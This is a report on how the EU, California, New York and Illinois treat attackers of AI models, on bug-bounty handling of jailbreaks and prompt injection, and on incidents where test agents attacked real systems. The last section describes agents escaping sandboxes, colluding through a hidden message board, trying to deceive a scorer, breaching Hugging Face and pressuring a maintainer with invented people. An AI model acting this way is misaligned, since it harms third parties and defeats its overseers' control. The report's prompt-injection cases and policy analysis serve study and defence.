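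Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. The robustness duty concerns errors and faults, while the cybersecurity duty concerns "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a weakness to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it works. Article 15 lists several such attacks, including corrupting training data and feeding a model inputs designed to make it fail. Someone who plants a prompt injection fits this description well, but a paying customer who uses a jailbreak fits it less clearly because he has permission to use the system. Neither article applies yet, and an ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system.

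Article 55 of the EU AI Act matters most for large developers. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk from the most capable models that could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety or society. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against cyberattack. Recital 110, in the Act's introduction, lists intentional misuse and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the risks to consider. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and following the voluntary Code of Practice is one way for developers to show that they comply.

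Article 55 therefore covers both misuse and theft of a model, provided the harm could be large. The poisoner's harm to a single victim would hardly count as a systemic risk, though a model that gave thousands of people the same help might pose one.

### California's catastrophes

All but a few provisions of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, and the rest start in 2027, according to the National Law Review. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The legislature plainly had attackers in mind, because it expressed concern in the bill's findings about catastrophic risks from both "malicious uses and malfunctions".

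The definition of catastrophic risk determines which attackers count. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
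- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evaded the control of its developer or user

These conditions leave out some very harmful attackers. A man who uses a model to build a conventional bomb and injures 60 people falls outside the definition, because the bomb isn't a chemical weapon and the man, not the model, committed the crime. A hacker who directs a model step by step through a $2 billion attack also seems to fall outside it, but one who leaves the model to carry out the attack unsupervised may fall inside. Sixty poisoners who each kill one person fall outside it too, because the harm must come from a single incident.

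The definition also excludes risk from the lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. It also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", the general kind of model behind today's chatbots.

This last exclusion is a test of marginal risk. It compares the model with textbooks, websites and other ordinary sources, so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's. The exclusion doesn't seem to cover a model that gathers scattered facts and corrects an attacker's mistakes, because a textbook doesn't answer questions and so isn't "substantially similar". A developer could still argue that such a model is only repeating public information.

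A developer covered by the main duties must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a capability could be catastrophic, what it does to reduce the risk, how it uses outsiders to test those measures, and how it protects unreleased weights from thieves inside and outside the company. California's legislature didn't specify how strong a thief or how persistent a misuser the developer has to stop, so each developer decides for itself. US nuclear regulators, by contrast, specify the kind of attacker that a power plant must be able to defeat.

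### New York's missing clause

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its text has already changed a great deal. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 included a rule about attackers that closely followed negligence law. Harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" counted as the result of a developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

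Applied to a jailbreak, the clause would have distinguished careless developers from careful ones, much as a court might. A known jailbreak left open for a month would probably have met all three conditions, while an attack that took a team of specialists six weeks using a previously unknown method might not have met the third.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025, but an amendment replaced it before it could take effect. She signed the amendment on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the entire earlier article and omits the clause on intervening human actors. It also replaces the original's "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk", as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

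Dropping the clause probably doesn't make developers answer for more crimes, because the amendment also dropped the ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban gave the clause most of its importance, since the state might have had to argue about whose act caused the harm in order to enforce it. Under the amended law, the attorney general can penalise a large developer for failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. None of these violations requires proof of who caused an injury.

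The amended law contains a weaker version of the old clause. A large developer may still assert that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm, but the law does not specify when that argument succeeds. Victims can't sue for a breach of the Act. They keep any rights they have under other law, so a court hearing a negligence claim would still have to decide whether the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation.

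### What Illinois auditors check

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. The Illinois law therefore covers the same attackers and has the same gaps.

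Illinois adds an independent audit. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

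Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work as intended. That is true of the processes but less clearly true of the safeguards, because the Act doesn't require the auditor to attack the model. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements on frameworks and disclosure, describes any material departures, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework.

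An audit makes it harder for a company to break its promises about attackers, but it doesn't make the promises stronger. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside specialists will spend six weeks trying to defeat the safeguards before each release. If they spend only one week, a competent auditor should find out and report it. But if the company promises only to run a fixed list of old jailbreaks, and does so, the auditor can report full compliance even though a new jailbreak would work in minutes.

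| Law | Attackers in scope | What the developer must do about them | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (not yet applied) | Outsiders who exploit a weakness; possibly malicious users, as "foreseeable misuse" | Assess foreseeable misuse; make the system resist attack | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Misusers who could do widespread harm; people who attack or steal the model | Test adversarially, reduce the risk, secure the model, report serious incidents | The same |
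| California SB 53 | Makers of mass-casualty weapons; people who set a model to commit catastrophic crimes unsupervised; thieves of unreleased weights | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California, but report within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
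| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 | As in New York |

### One attack under four laws

Imagine that in 2029 a man with some training in chemistry spends three weeks defeating the safeguards of a large developer's newest model. The model gives him expert-level help that he couldn't have found in any public source, and he releases a chemical weapon in a railway station, seriously injuring 60 people. The developer's framework had promised a six-week adversarial test before release, but the developer stopped the test after one week to meet a launch date.

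The European Commission could investigate whether the developer had properly tested the model and reduced the risk, as Article 55 requires. The shortened test would be strong evidence that it hadn't. The Commission wouldn't need to show that a longer test would have stopped the attacker. The developer would also have to report the incident without undue delay.

The AI Act gives victims no right to compensation, but they might have a claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a third party's act doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability if a defect in the product also caused the damage. Victims would still have to show that a model is defective if its safeguards can be bypassed, and that the defect helped cause their injuries.

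Under California's SB 53, the attack counts as a catastrophe because it seriously hurt more than 50 people and the model gave expert-level help with a chemical weapon. The developer must report it within 15 days of discovering it. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for the broken promise about testing, but the victims would receive none of it. If the developer had completed its test and followed the rest of its framework, it would have broken no duty under the law, however many people were hurt.

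The result would be similar in New York, though the deadline for the report would be shorter and the penalty would be higher if the developer had broken the law before. Blaming the attacker wouldn't answer the charge that the developer had broken its own framework.

In Illinois, the yearly audit might have exposed the shortened test. If the auditor visited before the attack, the company might have had to finish the test or explain publicly why it hadn't. But the finding might come too late if, for example, the model came out in February and the auditor arrived in November.

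If the man had injured 45 people, the attack wouldn't count as a catastrophe under the three state laws, although the developer would have been just as negligent. The developer would still have broken its framework, and an attorney general could still seek a penalty for that. Either way, the injured would have to seek compensation under other law, because none of the three Acts gives them a right to sue for a breach.

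### Whether developers should pay

People who favour liability argue that it gives a company a reason to prevent harm to strangers. Judge Learned Hand put the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A precaution costs B, the probability of the harm it would prevent is P, and the loss is L. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution for which

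B < P × L

Suppose a better safeguard costs $2 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $500 million attack from 1% to 0.5%. The developer should buy it, because it prevents an expected loss of $2.5 million a year (0.005 × $500 million). But if the developer faces only a $1 million penalty for an attack, the safeguard saves it at most $5,000 a year (0.005 × $1 million), so the developer has little financial reason to buy it. If the developer had to compensate the victims, its financial interest would match the public's.

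The formula works better for ordinary misuse than for rare attacks, where a jury can't estimate P any better than an engineer can.

Under a stricter rule, strict liability, a developer would have to pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from advanced AI, would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. This would remove the difficulty that Qi and colleagues identified, because a victim wouldn't need a settled standard of care. It would also give developers a reason to look for safeguards that no regulator or rival has thought of. A court might still have to decide whether an attacker's crime broke the chain of causation, unless the law settled that too.

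Opponents think it's unfair to hold a company responsible for someone else's crime. The campaign group Alliance for the Future objected in *The Wrong Fix* that the original New York bill would make developers responsible for harms "they did not cause and could not control", even where other companies had modified the model. It also claimed that a developer would have to prove its innocence. This exaggerates what the bill did. Victims couldn't sue under it, and its clause on intervening human actors excluded harms that the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen or prevented.

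The objection is stronger against strict liability. A developer that had taken every precaution anyone could suggest would still have to pay, possibly more than it owned. Companies might respond by withholding useful models or refusing harmless questions about poisons, including those from a parent whose child has swallowed bleach. The developer of an open-weight model would be in the hardest position. Supporters of strict liability can reply that this is a reason to think harder before releasing the weights.

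A negligence rule is less unfair, because the developer pays for its own carelessness and the criminal remains liable too. Courts in many American states can divide the damages between them. But where a state lets victims collect the whole sum from either defendant, the division may mean little in practice, because victims will collect from the one with money.

Legislators have proposed both limiting and expanding developers' liability. The *RISE Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would give developers conditional immunity from civil liability for certain errors. It concerns professionals, such as doctors, who use AI in their work for clients, so it wouldn't protect a developer from claims by the poisoner's victims. Another U.S. Senate bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, would treat a product that breaks an applicable safety statute as defective with respect to the risks the statute was meant to reduce.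 If courts treated laws like SB 53 as safety statutes, a developer that skipped a promised test could face claims from victims as well as a state penalty.

A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, suggests another way to supply the missing standard. A developer with a suitable safety protocol could satisfy one of the bill's requirements by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security rules of the EU's Code of Practice. Developers would like the certainty of such a rule, but whether it protected the public would depend on how well the chosen standard dealt with attackers. A standard written for mass-casualty weapons would be little help to a court if a man used a model to poison one relative. The victim's family would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, and their best evidence might be a record showing that the developer had known about the jailbreak he used and had not fixed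 it.

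## Who handles reports of jailbreaks and prompt injection

Developers often learn of a flaw from an outsider. Many software companies run a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws. Before the company pays or fixes anything, an employee has to decide whether the report describes a security vulnerability, a safety defect or something the company doesn't consider a flaw.

### Who attacks whom

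A man who uses a jailbreak to get advice on poisoning a relative is the chatbot's own user. He wants the advice, so he won't report the flaw, and the relative doesn't know the flaw exists. If the developer notices him, it can suspend his account.

In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of an outsider's hidden instructions. The user would gladly report the attack but may never notice it. Suspending the user's account would only punish the victim, and the outsider may not have an account to suspend.

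Jailbreaks and prompt injection also need different defences. To stop a jailbreak, the developer has to recognise a dangerous request. An injected request to send a file may look harmless, since assistants send files for their users every day, so the developer has to work out who made the request.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop it by telling the database which part of the input is data, but today's language models don't enforce a division between instructions and data. The centre advises organisations to make prompt injection less likely and to limit the damage when it succeeds.

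### One report and three refusals

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a developer's model to build an assistant into its app. The assistant can read a customer's prescriptions, search the web and send messages. A researcher hides instructions in a web page and asks the assistant about hay fever. The assistant reads the page and sends her list of prescriptions to an outside address. She has tested only her own account, but the same page would work on other customers.

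She writes to the developer's security team. The engineer who reads her report sees that nobody broke into the company's servers and that the software ran as its programmers intended. The model followed instructions in some text, so he tells her this is a model safety issue.

The safety team checks whether the model gives people dangerous or hateful content, and a list of prescriptions is neither. The reviewer adds that the pharmacy chain chose to let the assistant send messages to any address, and suggests that she contact the chain.

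The chain's IT manager replies that the chain followed the developer's instructions and can't retrain a model it rents. He advises her to report the flaw to the developer.

Each of them has a point, but each could also do something about the leak. The chain could stop the assistant from sending prescriptions to addresses that the customer hasn't approved. The safety team could train the model to resist instructions in web pages. The security team could treat the leak like any other theft of health data and warn other businesses that use the model, which would remain exposed if only the chain acted.

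A company could avoid the first refusal with a rule that the team receiving a report keeps it until another team accepts it. The rule wouldn't oblige the pharmacy chain to accept a report, so the developer and the chain would need to agree in their contract who handles such reports.

### What the four companies accept

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all separate flaws in software from problems with what a model writes, though they divide prompt injection differently.

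| Programme | Accepts | Excludes or sends elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Flaws in its software and services | Jailbreaks and other content problems, which go to a feedback form |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Prompt injection that reliably hijacks a victim's agent; other harmful actions by agents; ways round account bans | Jailbreaks, apart from occasional private campaigns |
| Anthropic public bounty | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and invented facts; jailbreak reports go to a separate address |
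| Anthropic model safety bounty | Jailbreaks that work across a wide range of questions about biological threats | Technical flaws, which go to the security programme |
| Google AI bounty | Prompt injection with real effects on a victim; theft of data or models | Jailbreaks and offensive output, which go to feedback forms in its products |
| Microsoft's AI classifications and Copilot bounty | Prompt injection that harms another user; some harmful content | Prompt injection that affects only the attacker |

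In the late 2025 version of its security bounty, OpenAI said that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses unless they had a verifiable effect on the security of a service. One example of an excluded issue was getting the model to tell you how to do bad things, which is what the poisoner does.

The public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched on 25 March covers part of what the security bounty left out. It expressly accepts reports of prompt injection in which an outsider tricks a victim's agent into leaking information or doing harm, even if the report doesn't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Staff from both programmes sort the reports together and can move them between the two. The safety programme still excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may pay case by case for other flaws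 that lead directly to "user harm" and have a discrete fix, but the poisoner's victim isn't a user, so a strict reader could exclude harm to him too. A researcher could earn a reward for showing that a banned poisoner can get back into the service, but not for showing the jailbreak he would then use.

OpenAI also requires an injection to work at least half the time. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a post on a personal blog, objects that such rules exclude most real findings, because a model may respond differently to the same text each time. Its example is an injection that works 8% of the time. An attacker who emailed that injection to 1,000 people with vulnerable assistants could expect to hijack about 80 of the assistants. A threshold spares staff from investigating flukes that nobody can repeat, but a company could get the same benefit by asking researchers how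 many times they tried the injection and how often it worked.

Anthropic doesn't mention prompt injection by name in its public bounty policy, dated 7 May 2026. If an injected instruction makes Claude leak a file, whoever reads the report has to decide whether that is a flaw in the code, which is in scope, or a problem with the model's responses, which isn't. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes adversarial testing of its models and gives a different address for jailbreaks from the one in the bounty policy, so even a researcher who knows she has found a jailbreak could be unsure where to send it.

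Google's AI bug bounty programme, announced in October 2025, seems to exclude prompt injections that only change what the model writes, and to accept those that make it act against someone. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injection, jailbreaks and alignment problems were out of scope. But Particle News listed two injections that qualify: one that unlocks a victim's smart lock and one that sends a summary of the victim's emails to an attacker.

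Microsoft rates prompt injection by its effect on another user. An attack that steals that user's data or acts in their name is "critical" if it works without a click from them and "important" if it needs one. Microsoft's Copilot bounty normally pays nothing for an injection that affects only the person who wrote it. For harmful content, Microsoft decides only whether a report is in scope and gives it no severity rating. One of its content categories is material that greatly reduces the effort or expertise a crime requires. Advice on how to poison someone might belong there, but without a severity rating nobody can rank it against a leaked email.

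### Why jailbreaks are usually excluded

Developers who exclude jailbreaks but not prompt injection may do so because an injection has a recognisable victim, often a paying customer, and engineers can limit the damage without fixing the model. The pharmacy chain can block messages to unknown addresses, but no comparable restriction on the poisoner's account would stop him from reading an answer and acting on it. The lack of a complete fix can't be the only reason for excluding jailbreaks, because prompt injection has no complete fix either.

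Developers do pay for jailbreaks that meet a definition set in advance. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted applicants receive a set of harmful questions about biology and try to get past the company's filters. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, a technique that works across many questions. Staff grade how detailed and accurate the answers are. OpenAI (2026) turned a similar contest into a permanent private programme in July and doubled the reward to $50,000. Both companies require participants to sign confidentiality agreements.

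These programmes suggest that jailbreaks can fit into a bounty. A fixed set of questions and a grading scale make a jailbreak a specific finding that staff can reproduce and rank. But the questions concern biological threats, so a jailbreak that reveals only how to poison one person earns no bounty.

A report may also be excluded because the answer is available elsewhere. An earlier version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools, including harmful questions whose answers are online. This applies the idea of marginal risk to a single report. It avoids paying for reports of information that is already public, but the person sorting reports has to judge quickly whether a chatbot has merely repeated a web page or combined several into a usable plan.

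### Disputes over the threat model

Security researcher Johann Rehberger found in 2025 that hidden instructions could make Claude send a user's private data, including past conversations, to an attacker's account. He reported this to Anthropic on 25 October. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, he writes that Anthropic closed his report an hour later as a model safety issue outside its programme. He argued that this was a security vulnerability because an outsider could steal data. Anthropic's documentation already described the danger and told users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly.

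SecurityWeek reported that after Rehberger published his findings, Anthropic told him that such data theft was in scope after all and blamed a mistake in its process. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* also reported that Anthropic now treats such flaws as reportable. But the bounty policy Anthropic issued six months later still doesn't name prompt injection, so a new staff member could make the same mistake.

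In February 2026, the browser security company LayerX reported a flaw in extensions that let Claude's desktop app use other software on a computer. Its report, *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, describes a user who asks Claude to check his calendar and "take care of it". If an outsider has put instructions into a calendar event, Claude may run the outsider's program on the user's computer. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and said it affected 50 extensions.

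When LayerX published its report on a flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic had decided not to fix it. Anthropic said the problem "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. Anthropic's spokesperson said that users must have deliberately installed the tools and allowed them to run without asking permission, and that users should install them with care, like other third-party software. LayerX's researcher, Roy Paz, answered that assistants are useful only with deep access to people's data, and that developers then disclaim responsibility for what happens to it. He called for a "shared responsibility" model that states who protects each part.

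Anthropic and LayerX disagree about what the user consented to. Anthropic treats permission to run a tool as covering what the tool later does. LayerX thinks a user who lets Claude run programs hasn't agreed to run a program chosen by a stranger who sent a calendar invitation. LayerX has the better argument on consent, since few users would expect that result. Anthropic's point is still relevant to severity, because the attack works only on people who have installed a particular combination of tools and turned off the prompts. LayerX gave its own discovery a score of 10, but that score doesn't show how many of the extensions' roughly 10,000 users met those conditions.

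Anthropic draws a similar line for Claude Code, its programming assistant. The company accepts reports of ways to bypass the permission prompt that appears before a command runs. But it holds the user responsible if they chose to accept all edits automatically and other software then runs an edited file. Under its documentation, users are also responsible for reviewing commands before approving them. That is reasonable for a programmer who can read the command, but much less so for a pharmacy customer.

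A vendor may also dismiss a report because it expects another of its defences to deal with the problem. In 2025 the security company Tenable found a prompt injection weakness in GitHub Copilot Chat, another programming assistant. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, the vendor said this was not a security issue because Workspace Trust, a feature that asks users whether they trust a folder of files, should deal with it. Tenable had spent four weeks trying to find someone to accept the report. GitHub sent it to an outside reporting site that Tenable said it couldn't use, and Tenable eventually submitted the finding to Microsoft, GitHub's owner.

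The vendor's argument holds if users open untrusted files in the restricted mode. An assessor who accepts the argument should record that assumption, as a safety engineer would, so that someone rechecks it if users are found to click "trust" out of habit.

### Flaws that vendors pay for and don't announce

A developer may accept a report without telling its customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how researcher Aonan Guan found that outsiders could hijack three programming agents and steal keys to other systems. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, paid him $100 and added a warning to its documentation. GitHub first called his finding a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500. Google paid an undisclosed sum.

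None of the three published an advisory or assigned a CVE, a number in a public list of known vulnerabilities. Companies use software to check their systems against this list, so a customer running an old version of one of these agents would get no warning. Guan's payment matches a rule in Anthropic's 2026 bounty policy, which sets a $100 reward for reports that lead only to a documentation change. Under such a rule, a company can respond to a critical flaw just by explaining the risk in its documentation, which many users won't read.

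CVE numbers suit some AI flaws better than others. OpenAI (2025) doesn't assign them to jailbreaks, and generally doesn't assign them to flaws on its own servers. Customers can't install a fix for a program that runs only on OpenAI's computers, but they can update or remove an agent they run themselves, so the case for assigning CVE numbers to Guan's findings is much stronger.

### Whether a harmless jailbreak matters

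Suppose a student gets a chatbot to insult him like a pirate, although the developer has trained it never to be rude. A security researcher will count the broken safeguard itself as a failure, but a safety assessor will find that nobody was hurt.

The bounty programmes mostly take the safety assessor's view. OpenAI gives rude language as an example of a jailbreak it won't pay for, and tianpan.co would give a low rank, or none, to a fictional character who says forbidden things with no real effect. But 0din, Mozilla's bounty programme, pays for the broken safeguard itself. It offers $500 to $1,000 for getting a model to produce restricted content, far less than the $15,000 it offers for extracting a model's weights. The output still matters, because 0din won't pay for some content, such as advice on illegal drugs from one of Amazon's models.

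Microsoft (2024) took a position between the two, writing that a jailbreak's impact depends on which guardrail it gets past. The student's trick may defeat only the rule against rudeness, or it may also defeat a separate filter for questions about poison. The output alone doesn't show which, so the developer has to try the same trick on dangerous questions.

Developers already have suitable test questions, at least for biology, and could automatically try each new trick on them. Staff would treat the report as urgent if the trick worked and simply record it if not. This would be better than asking outsiders to prove the danger themselves, since a researcher who is paid only for harmful output has a reason to produce some. The test would take staff time, and a popular chatbot may attract thousands of reports, many of them duplicates. Still, it would let staff judge the student's report by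 what it revealed about the safeguard, without treating his insult as a harm in itself.

Staff also need a way to score what they find. Intigriti's *Beyond CVSS* argues that the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the scale LayerX used, still suits many security flaws in AI, but that safety findings need scores based on what could happen to a particular customer. A leaked password is dangerous almost anywhere, while wrong advice about doses matters far more in the pharmacy's app than in a game. A developer can describe how to trigger such advice, but may need the pharmacy to judge its consequences.

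### Reporting a flaw once

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on its rivals' models. Anthropic encourages researchers to tell other companies, but asks them to send a separate report to each. A researcher who finds a flaw in six products has to follow six sets of rules and may get six different answers about whether the flaw is in scope.

Longpre and colleagues (2025) proposed a more coordinated system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They want researchers to report AI flaws on a standard form, so that staff can reproduce and sort the reports more easily. Developers would accept reports of a broad range of flaws and promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. A shared system would then pass each report to everyone it might affect. In the pharmacy example, the developer, the chain and other businesses using the model could all receive the researcher's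 report, so none of them could assume it had gone only to someone else.

Broad acceptance would help most with the reports that companies now reject without reading closely, but it wouldn't determine who has to act. The three people who refused the pharmacy report had all read it, and could refuse it again even with a better form. Longpre and colleagues' system would need someone with authority to assign the report, or at least a public record of who had declined it.

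Sharing also creates a danger, because anyone can copy a jailbreak once it is public. Some flaws will stay open for months because nobody knows how to fix them. Anthropic therefore has a fair reason to forbid participants in its biology programme to disclose jailbreaks without permission, even after it has dealt with them. But a rival whose model has the same weakness may hear of it only if Anthropic passes the report on or lets the researcher do so. A coordinating body could tell the rival's engineers in confidence.

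## When the AI system itself carries out the attack

A person who wants something the developer has tried to prevent is behind a jailbreak or a prompt injection, but an AI system can also carry out an attack without such a person. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents took login credentials and private code and ran their own programs on Hugging Face's servers, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to.

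A risk assessment that sorts harms by intent has no obvious place for this break-in. If only people can intend harm, it was an accident and belongs to the safety team, though to the victim it looked like the work of skilled criminals. If a program that reasons its way towards a goal can also intend harm, it was an attack and belongs to the security team, which had no human attacker to put in its threat model. Sorting by the direction of harm also gives two answers. The break-in was a safety matter for OpenAI, because its system harmed the outside world, and a security matter for Hugging Face, because the outside world harmed its system.

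### What OpenAI was testing, and what it assumed

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises. Each requires an agent to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back a secret code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. Most of the agents that went astray ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use with more safeguards.

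Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The agents needed ordinary software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a shared internal store instead of the internet. The arrangement was safe only if agents couldn't use the store to escape their sandboxes or communicate with one another.

Both assumptions had already failed in May. An agent in training needed a missing file and left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and they came to use the store as a message board. By 26 May agents had also used it to reach the internet, and an internal team saw some of this.

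On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the store, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood what the message board meant. By 8 July agents had found another route to the internet.

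### Breaking in to get round a rule that didn't exist

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used a new message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

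The trouble usually began when an agent was given an impossible exercise. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents stuck on these exercises looked for ways to cheat, found the message board and worked together. Within hours they had figured out how to calculate the flag for any exercise.

The agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, so instead of just handing them in, hundreds of agents looked for ways to deceive the scorer. One acted as a coordinator and, while it was active, gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own exercise to learn something useful for the rest.

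The agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of similar tests, with clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July they found working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Over the next three days they exploited weaknesses in the company's systems, ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Their recorded reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Early on 12 July many of them stopped, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

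OpenAI hadn't set up the check that the agents feared. They could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

The two investigations differ on why the agents broke in. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their exercises, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. METR's explanation fits better, since the agents could already calculate the flags. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test, not to harm Hugging Face.

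METR's findings have limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. Because the transcripts were so long, the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of them, and they caught it making errors. The count of agents on the board is fairly reliable, since it matches the number of transcripts OpenAI found with a simple text search for the board, but the account of what the agents were thinking is less reliable.

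### Similar incidents at Anthropic and in Britain

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that the company's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but the partner's environment was connected by mistake.

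Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. The third, an internal research model, broke into a company's application but stopped when it realised the target was real.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and took back much of that judgement. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its attack, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model usually continued the attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now faults its models for interpreting evidence in ways that let them carry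 on and for being reckless about harm.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same kind of behaviour in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

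In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real harm. Errors in the prompt had made some agents believe the exercise had no permitted solution. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks are only part of the explanation.

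| Tests | What the testers relied on | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sandboxes with no route to the internet | Agents found unknown flaws in a shared service |
| Anthropic and its partner | An environment with no internet connection | The connection was open and nobody had checked |
| AISI | The models' restraint in using an open connection | Some agents turned the connection against real people |

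### An accident, an attack and a failed assumption

OpenAI did not intend the break-in, which was a by-product of a test. Its first public statement (OpenAI, 2026), published on 21 July under the heading "Security", still called the event a security incident. By late August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the agents' actions as misaligned with their tasks. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, had failed as much as security.

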